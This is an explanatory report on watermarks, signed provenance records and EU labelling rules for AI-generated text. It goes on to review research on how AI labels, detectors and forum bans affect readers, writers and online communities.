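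The biggest gap in watermarking is models whose operators leave the watermark out. The program that runs a model adds the watermark as it picks each word, so anyone who downloads a model and runs it on their own computer can have the program use ordinary random numbers instead. No law or agreement among the large companies changes this. Someone who wants unmarked text can choose a model without a watermark, while an honest student who uses Claude for a permitted translation will get marked text.

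Most people can't check text for Claude's watermark. Anthropic's detector is in a private preview for organisations such as regulators, news media, fact-checkers, researchers and educational institutions, as well as some companies. A newspaper can apply for access, but a Substack reader can't use the detector to check a newsletter.

### Signed origin records

C2PA is an open standard for attaching a signed record of origin to a file. When Claude creates a supported image, for example, it adds a note that Claude processed the file, with a cryptographic signature that shows whether anyone has tampered with it. Cameras and photo-editing programs can add similar notes.

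Signed metadata works much less well for text. A document file can carry it, but the metadata stays in the file when someone copies a paragraph into a forum post. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) therefore asks for only a watermark on plain text, while most other content needs both a watermark and signed metadata.

Even when a record is intact, these tools verify which device or program produced a file and whether it has changed since, not whether a human made it without AI, as Abbas, Chesterman and Putra (2026) point out in *Beyond Falsehoods 2026*. If an author retyped a chatbot's essay in a word processor that signs its files, the signature would correctly name the word processor. A record that names an AI system is more informative, but anyone can remove it by saving the text in another format. C2PA could also carry better evidence,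 such as the proofs about the writing process that Condrey suggests attaching.

### What EU law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act gives developers and publishers different duties. Companies that provide AI systems must put machine-detectable marks on the text, images, audio and video their systems generate. The marks have to be effective and robust only as far as is technically feasible, which allows for the weaknesses of text watermarks. Companies can sign the Code of Practice to show that they comply. It requires a free detection tool but lets them restrict text-watermark detection to verified experts until the methods improve.

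Publishers must tell readers if AI generated or manipulated a text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the Commission's guidelines define these matters broadly, covering politics, justice, public health and consumer safety, as well as cultural, financial and scientific developments open to public debate. The Act doesn't count people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes as deployers, so a hobbyist's forum post needs no notice.

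A large exemption also lets publishers leave a text unlabelled if it has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. According to William Fry, another law firm, the guidelines require the reviewer to examine the substance, including the facts, so a quick or automated check isn't enough. Readers must be able to find out who is responsible, and the exemption no longer applies if AI makes substantial changes after the editor has signed off.

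Under the exemption, a named person's responsibility matters more than who chose the words. A newspaper can publish an entirely model-written article without a label if an editor has checked it properly and the publisher takes responsibility for it, while a small site that posts the same article unread has to label it. This is a sensible way to discourage unchecked text, but it means that a missing AI label in a European newspaper doesn't imply that a human wrote the article. Readers who care who chose the words would still need a "human-written" mark.

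The duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Le360's *Anthropic begins marking Claude-generated content with invisible watermarks* reports that systems already on the market by then had until 2 December to start marking their output, and that publishers and developers don't have to mark older material. PPC Land puts fines for publishers at up to 3% of turnover.

The Code is voluntary. By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed at least one of its two parts, and 103 had signed the one for developers, according to the European Commission (2026). They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two large Chinese developers of downloadable models, are not on the list. Both must still obey Article 50 if they offer AI systems in the EU, but would have to show another way that they comply.

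China issued rules on labelling AI-generated content in 2025. Abbas and colleagues count them among the few that put duties on platforms and AI developers. California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as Article 50. CREATe calls the two very similar, but the California act covers images, video and audio, not text.

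## What labels and filters do to discussion

Detectors, signed promises and watermarks can help establish where a text came from, but not why a reader should care if the argument is sound and the facts are right. People who run forums usually argue that origin matters either because a post is testimony from its author or because the effort of writing it is a sign that it is worth reading.

### A post as testimony

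*LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), an essay that influenced LessWrong's rules, makes the argument in four steps:

1. When people share words, they care about the words but also, and even mainly, about the thoughts of whoever produced them.
2. As of 2025, a language model's text has no such thoughts behind it.
3. So a model's text can't do the job in communication that a person's text does.
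4. So nobody should share a model's text as if a person had written it.

LessWrong's moderators avoid a long dispute about whether models have thoughts by arguing that the objection to AI text holds as long as the named author didn't write the words. People usually object to plagiarism because it steals credit, but it also misinforms readers about what the author believes. If a reader asks why the author is so confident of a claim, the true answer may be that the author didn't write that sentence and, on rereading it, isn't confident.

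Reports of inner experience, such as "I was surprised by X", are the clearest case, and they appear often in posts on the site. When an engineer with long experience of a system writes this about a test result, readers learn that a knowledgeable person expected something else. That evidence is false if a model added the phrase, because nobody was surprised. The moderators think editing seldom fixes such a passage. Another moderator puts more weight on the idea that people vouch for what they post. Anyone who posts a sentence implies that it is interesting and adds to the conversation, even if it doesn't state their own opinion.

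The argument is weaker for proofs and code, which a reader can check without trusting the author's experience. Willison (2026), who blogs about language models, makes a similar distinction. Willison lets a model update software documentation but personally writes any text that expresses opinions or uses "I", and removes the model's explanations of why the software works as it does because the model made them up.

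One LessWrong commenter objected that humans are terrible at testimony too. However, a participant in *[Pitch] Narrowed Any*, a thread on the Swift programming language's forum, argued that conscience and fear for their reputation stop most people from taking a bluff too far. Models lack both restraints, and it is psychologically much easier to leave a model's convincing but unfounded sentence in a draft than to write one. If so, even an honest author's "I stand by every sentence" is a weaker assurance for AI-written text than for the author's own prose.

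### Effort as a sign of worth

In *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy*, the essayist Gwern proposes that a comment should never take much less effort to write than to read. Someone who pastes in a chatbot's answer gives readers nothing they couldn't have got from the chatbot, and they have to read it to find that out.

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained that an act requiring effort can distinguish able people from less able ones if it is harder for the less able. For example, employers can learn something about applicants from a degree if weaker students find it harder to earn. Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, builds on this work to ask what happens when AI makes the act easier.

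To illustrate the mechanism with invented numbers, suppose that any writer would work up to 10 hours to be recognised as worth reading, and that a careful post takes the following time.

| Post | Writer with something to say | Writer without |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 words, unaided | 4 hours | 12 hours |
| 1,000 words, with a model | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
| 10,000 words, with a model | 5 hours | 10 hours |

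Without AI, only the first writer posts, because the second would spend 12 hours for a reward worth 10. Readers can therefore take a careful 1,000-word post as a sign that the writer has something to say. With AI, both writers gain by posting, so readers can no longer tell them apart this way. The first writer could still stand out by writing slightly more than 10,000 words, which wouldn't be worth the second writer's time. But that would take over five hours, more than the original post took without AI, and readers would face ten times as much text. Vaccari's model has the same feature, and the extra work can outweigh everything the tool saves.

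Able writers could instead offer evidence that a model can't easily supply, such as Vaccari's example of a supervised work trial. On a forum, the nearest equivalents are probably a record of good posts and sensible answers to questions in the comments. Employers already seem to be relying more on this kind of evidence. Vaccari cites two 2025 studies that found written job applications had become less informative, and in one of them employers turned to work histories.

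Rules that demand effort also stop working. For *There Has To Be a Lot That We’re Missing* (2023), Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman interviewed 15 Reddit moderators that summer. One moderated r/changemyview, where members invite others to argue against their opinions and posts must have at least 500 characters. A member accused of using AI replied that they had "just asked ChatGPT to do it" because of this minimum.

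Text that takes little effort to produce can also drive good writers away. George Akerlof described the mechanism in 1970 using the market for used cars. Buyers who can't recognise a bad car (a "lemon") offer an average price, so owners of good cars decline to sell. Suppose a forum receives 100 posts a week, of which 60 are good and 40 are worthless. A reader would spend 10 minutes on a good post and none on a worthless one, but can't tell them apart and so spends 6 minutes on each. If the forum starts receiving another 100 worthless posts a week, only 60 in 200 are good, and the reader spends 3 minutes on each. Good writers who find posting worthwhile only if a reader spends at least 5 minutes on their post then leave, which lowers the average quality further.

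On a real forum the decline would be slower, because writers differ in how much attention they need and readers can also rely on votes and familiar names. Akerlof pointed out that guarantees and brand names help buyers judge the quality of goods. A reliable "human-written" label could similarly help readers choose posts, provided that they care about human authorship or that it is associated with quality.

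### The case for judging only the quality

The table supports the opposite conclusion if the 12-hour writer is an engineer who knows the subject well but writes English slowly. Before AI, this engineer didn't post, and readers missed a good post because the effort required depended on fluency rather than knowledge. With a model, the engineer can post after an hour's work. The same applies to a doctor with only an hour free in the evening.

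A member quoted in *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* relies on Claude to put their thoughts into ordinary language. In one discussion, their comment written with Claude received 13 upvotes, while their comment written without it received 1. Two comments are weak evidence, and voters may have rewarded the smoother prose, but a strict rule would have discouraged the comment that readers preferred.

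Five of the 15 moderators whom Lloyd and colleagues interviewed thought that much AI posting came from a good-natured wish to take part. Three mentioned members who used AI to improve their English, and considered this legitimate. But the same three valued hearing the member's own voice, even if it was imperfect, and not only getting correct information.

Gwern takes a middle position and accepts AI-written text that a person has improved. The author must check that the references exist and support the claims, that the text makes sense, and that the model's edits are improvements. This moves the required effort from wording to checking, which would suit the engineer, who can check technical claims quickly.

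The dispute depends largely on how easily readers can recognise quality. One LessWrong commenter asked why a policy on AI matters if moderators need some way to judge posts anyway. But somebody has to read a post to judge it, and fluent prose no longer helps them decide which posts deserve a closer look. Judging only quality therefore works best where quality is easy to check, as with code that can be tested, and works badly for accounts of personal experience, which may be well written, plausible and false.

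Readers also disagree about whether AI-assisted posts are worth reading. One LessWrong member reported always getting great value from posts that Jan Kulveit, another member, writes with a model. A second reader said that even moderately AI-assisted posts had never been worth their time.

### Whether AI text crowds people out

The best evidence comes from books. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* ran the Pangram detector on the full text of 14,419 self-published novels, such as romances and thrillers, and matched them to daily Amazon sales. None of the books disclosed whether they contained AI text. Pangram flagged more than 25% of the text in a fifth of them. These books made 12% of the sales in the period around their release, so they sold less on average than the others. But their share of all observed sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by the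 second quarter of 2026.

Authors whose books contained no detected AI text also earned less. The team compared books released in 2023 and 2025, counting revenue from pre-orders until 90 days after release. Average revenue from the human-written books fell in seven of eight genres, so the decline isn't just due to weak AI books lowering the average. It rose by 35% in fantasy, supernatural and horror, the genre that AI text had reached last and least.

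This fits Akerlof's story, but the study is observational. Readers may instead have lost interest in some genres, or more people may have started writing novels without AI. Revenue per book also rose in 2024 before it fell, which a steady influx of AI books doesn't explain. The study's most dramatic comparison, that the number of books selling each quarter grew 19-fold while revenue grew only 9-fold, is even weaker evidence. The sample contains only books released since January 2023, so it started with very few titles and was bound to grow fast. Readers may also have gained from lower prices and greater choice.

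There is less direct evidence about product reviews. Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, studied more than 13 million Trustpilot reviews of companies from 2023 and 2024, comparing verified reviews, which Trustpilot has linked to a real transaction, with unverified ones, which are easier to fake. In the week after OpenAI released a new model, unverified reviews became slightly more negative relative to verified ones and arrived in short bursts. The researchers suspect that firms use models to attack competitors, but they infer this from the timing because they can't identify individual AI-written reviews.

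AI can reduce participation in forums even when nobody posts AI text. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026) explains that people who ask a chatbot instead of a public site leave no answer for others to find. But AI may also let novices attempt answers they couldn't have written before. Research cited in *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found that AI tools can increase participation but make conversations seem less authentic and lower their quality. Another study it cites suggests that writing comments with AI could make them less polarised. None of this shows whether good contributors leave a forum because unlabelled AI text surrounds their posts, as Akerlof's argument predicts.

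### What an AI label changes in a reader's mind

Labels make readers slightly more sceptical of a text. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, showed headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines labelled "AI-generated" as less accurate and were less willing to share them, even when the headlines were true or written by a person. According to the study's full title, this is because people assume AI did all the work. A similar label on text that a model only polished could therefore mislead readers about how much AI did.

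*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) reports an experiment with a representative sample of 3,861 British adults. Everyone read an article about universal basic income that looked like a BBC news page, and half saw a note at the end saying that ChatGPT had generated it. The note lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale. It also made readers less interested in the policy, but didn't change their support for it or their general worry about misinformation. The effect on accuracy was smaller among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI.

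Labels also seem to do little to protect readers from persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. On average, the messages raised support by almost 10 points on a 100-point scale. This effect differed by 0.1 points between readers who saw the AI label and those who saw no label, with a margin of error of about 2 points. Nearly 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it, so the message persuaded them even though they knew its source. The researchers chose policies on which few people had firm views, and the results might differ for an issue like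 abortion.

Readers may judge the author more harshly than the text. *The effects of perceived AI use on content perceptions* (Rae, 2024) describes an experiment in which people read human-written news, travel, health and joke texts and were told that a person, a person with AI help or an AI had created them. Participants who thought AI was involved felt more negative about the creator and were less satisfied, but they didn't judge the content differently. Schilke and Reimann's experiments also found that people who disclose AI use are trusted less.

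A label that identifies where a text came from doesn't show whether the text is true, and some readers seem to misread it. The Debrief reports an experiment with over 400 participants in which AI labels made false science posts seem more credible and accurate ones less so. Most other experiments found that labels lowered belief in true and false texts alike, so the gain for false posts may not be a general effect. In both cases, though, readers are less likely to believe an honest scientist who uses a model to write a clear explanation and says so.

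### Posts that carry no label

If a site labels only some AI-written posts, readers may assume that a person wrote the rest. In the persuasion experiment, 39% of the people who saw no label thought a human had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the others were unsure. These participants saw no labelled messages, so their answers don't show how readers judge unlabelled posts on a site that labels some.

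In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users a dozen posts, half with AI-generated or AI-altered pictures and half with real news photographs. In two of the three groups, half of the AI pictures carried a label. The labels made people less likely to believe that the events in the labelled pictures had happened. They also made the unlabelled pictures seem more authentic, though this effect was about a fifth as large. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports the same effect on unlabelled media in experiments with 11,044 people.

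The spillover is small, but it would mostly help people who hide their AI use. Detectors miss some rewritten text, and the EA Forum deliberately leaves posts with a little AI writing unlabelled. If labels affect text as they do images, each of these posts gains some credibility from the labels around it. Explaining the system to readers may not prevent this. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), earlier research on warnings for disputed content found that items without a warning gained credibility even when participants knew how the warnings worked.

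Labels may also make readers more suspicious. The same paper describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people read Airbnb profiles written by humans. Calling a profile AI-written reduced trust only if participants believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. A platform that labels some posts tells readers that they are seeing such a mixture. These two effects could partly cancel out, and finding out which is stronger would require a test with real posts on a working forum.

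### How often readers accuse writers, and at what cost

*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) examined 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers. About 4.4% of them suggested that AI had written the book. The rate was 35% for books about generative AI and below 6% in each of the other seven categories. The rate among all reviews is probably much lower, since Dibia looked only at negative ones.

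Some of these reviewers had good evidence, such as an author who didn't seem to exist. Of the 36 reviews that clearly made the accusation, seven gave no evidence. Two of the 36 accusations were provably false, because the books came out in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. The others could be right or wrong, so two is only the minimum number of false accusations. Dibia thinks that "AI-generated" is becoming a general term for formulaic writing. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that people tended to think that humans had made the pictures they liked. If readers do the same with text, a dull writer who doesn't use AI is more likely to be accused than a lively one who does.

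The accusations of AI authorship had no detectable effect on the books' positions in the bestseller lists. The median rank was 5.5 for books with reviews that made the accusation and 7 for the others (lower is better). But every book in the study was a bestseller, so the study couldn't have included a book that an accusation had kept off the lists. One of the most accused titles kept an average of 4.1 stars even though half of its most visible critical reviews alleged AI authorship.

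Willison reports that many people assume models write all or part of his blog, partly because it is about language models and possibly because its software inserts em dashes. He published his policy on AI use partly in response. A well-known blogger can answer such suspicions once and link to the answer, but a first-time poster has no reputation to counter them.

A false suspicion can also harm a publisher. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults a news article with either a real agency photograph or a similar AI-generated image. Many participants thought the real photograph was AI-generated. Demand for the outlet's newsletter and ratings of its quality were about 10 percentage points lower among people who thought the image was AI-generated, including when it was real. People who already distrusted the outlet may have been more likely to doubt its pictures, so the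 belief may not have caused the whole difference.

Eight of the 15 Reddit moderators worried that AI text would spread distrust among members, partly through false accusations. One who moderated political discussions considered it uncivil to accuse another commenter of using AI. Substack's critics made a similar complaint about a scan that any reader can run, but nobody seems to have measured whether it has led to more accusations.

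### Who pays for strict rules

The closest thing to a test of a filter comes from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Eighteen of its communities banned AI-generated content in the months after ChatGPT's release. Moderators enforced the bans with detectors and their own judgement, deleting posts and sometimes suspending members. *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 of these communities with 85 similar ones without a ban.

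After a ban, members asked 13% more questions on average. The number of answers per question didn't change, but the share of questions whose asker accepted an answer within eight hours fell by 3.3 percentage points, from about 16%. Both effects appeared only in communities outside science and technology. Questions increased most where models were unreliable and people valued contact with others. Quickly accepted answers became rarer where models did well and personal contact mattered less. Members also wrote longer and more sociable posts.

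The results don't show whether the answers got better. An asker can accept a plausible but wrong answer from a model, so losing some of the quick answers may have done no harm. The study also covers just over four months, ending in April 2023, when models were much weaker than they are now. Ma and colleagues cite an earlier study, mostly of Stack Overflow, the network's programming site, which found that both questions and answers declined after a ban. A ban may therefore help a community about travel or parenting more than one about code.

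The ban in the Stack Exchange communities made some people wait longer for an acceptable answer. Members who had been using AI to write answers had to write their own or stop answering. For people writing in a second language, a strict rule can bring back the long hours shown in the earlier table, even if the detector treats their unaided prose fairly.

Strict rules also burden honest writers more than dishonest ones. When Illingworth put *Substack’s AI Detector and the Return of the Witch Hunt* through a rewriting tool, Pangram's rating of the post went from 100% AI to 100% human. A filter based on that score would have blocked the original, even though Illingworth openly admits to using AI, and let the disguised version through. Writers who follow LessWrong's rules also have to work out which passages need a label. One member complained that doing this for a draft from several months ago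 would take a lot of time, though a moderator doubted that such a draft would have met the old rules either.

Volunteer moderators do most of the enforcing. A moderator of r/explainlikeimfive, where people ask for simple explanations, told Lloyd and colleagues that AI text was far from the most common reason for removing a post but was the most threatening, because it was often hard to detect. Better detectors have made AI text easier to spot since 2023, but they don't help with appeals, and a site that automatically rejects posts will get more appeals.

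Nobody appears to have shown that a filter for AI-written text has improved a discussion. LinkedIn's reported 40% fall in views of slop doesn't show whether people had better conversations. The moderators of LessWrong and the EA Forum have explained their rules at length but don't seem to have published any comparison of their discussions before and after. Such a comparison would be hard to interpret anyway, because models, membership and topics change from month to month.

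A site could learn more by hiding flagged posts from a random half of its readers and comparing how often the two groups reply, correct mistakes and come back. This would measure the effect on readers, but not whether authors leave or learn to evade the detector, since flagged posts would still reach half the readers. Measuring the effect on authors would require a network such as Reddit or Stack Exchange to introduce the filter in randomly chosen communities and leave the others unfiltered for several months.
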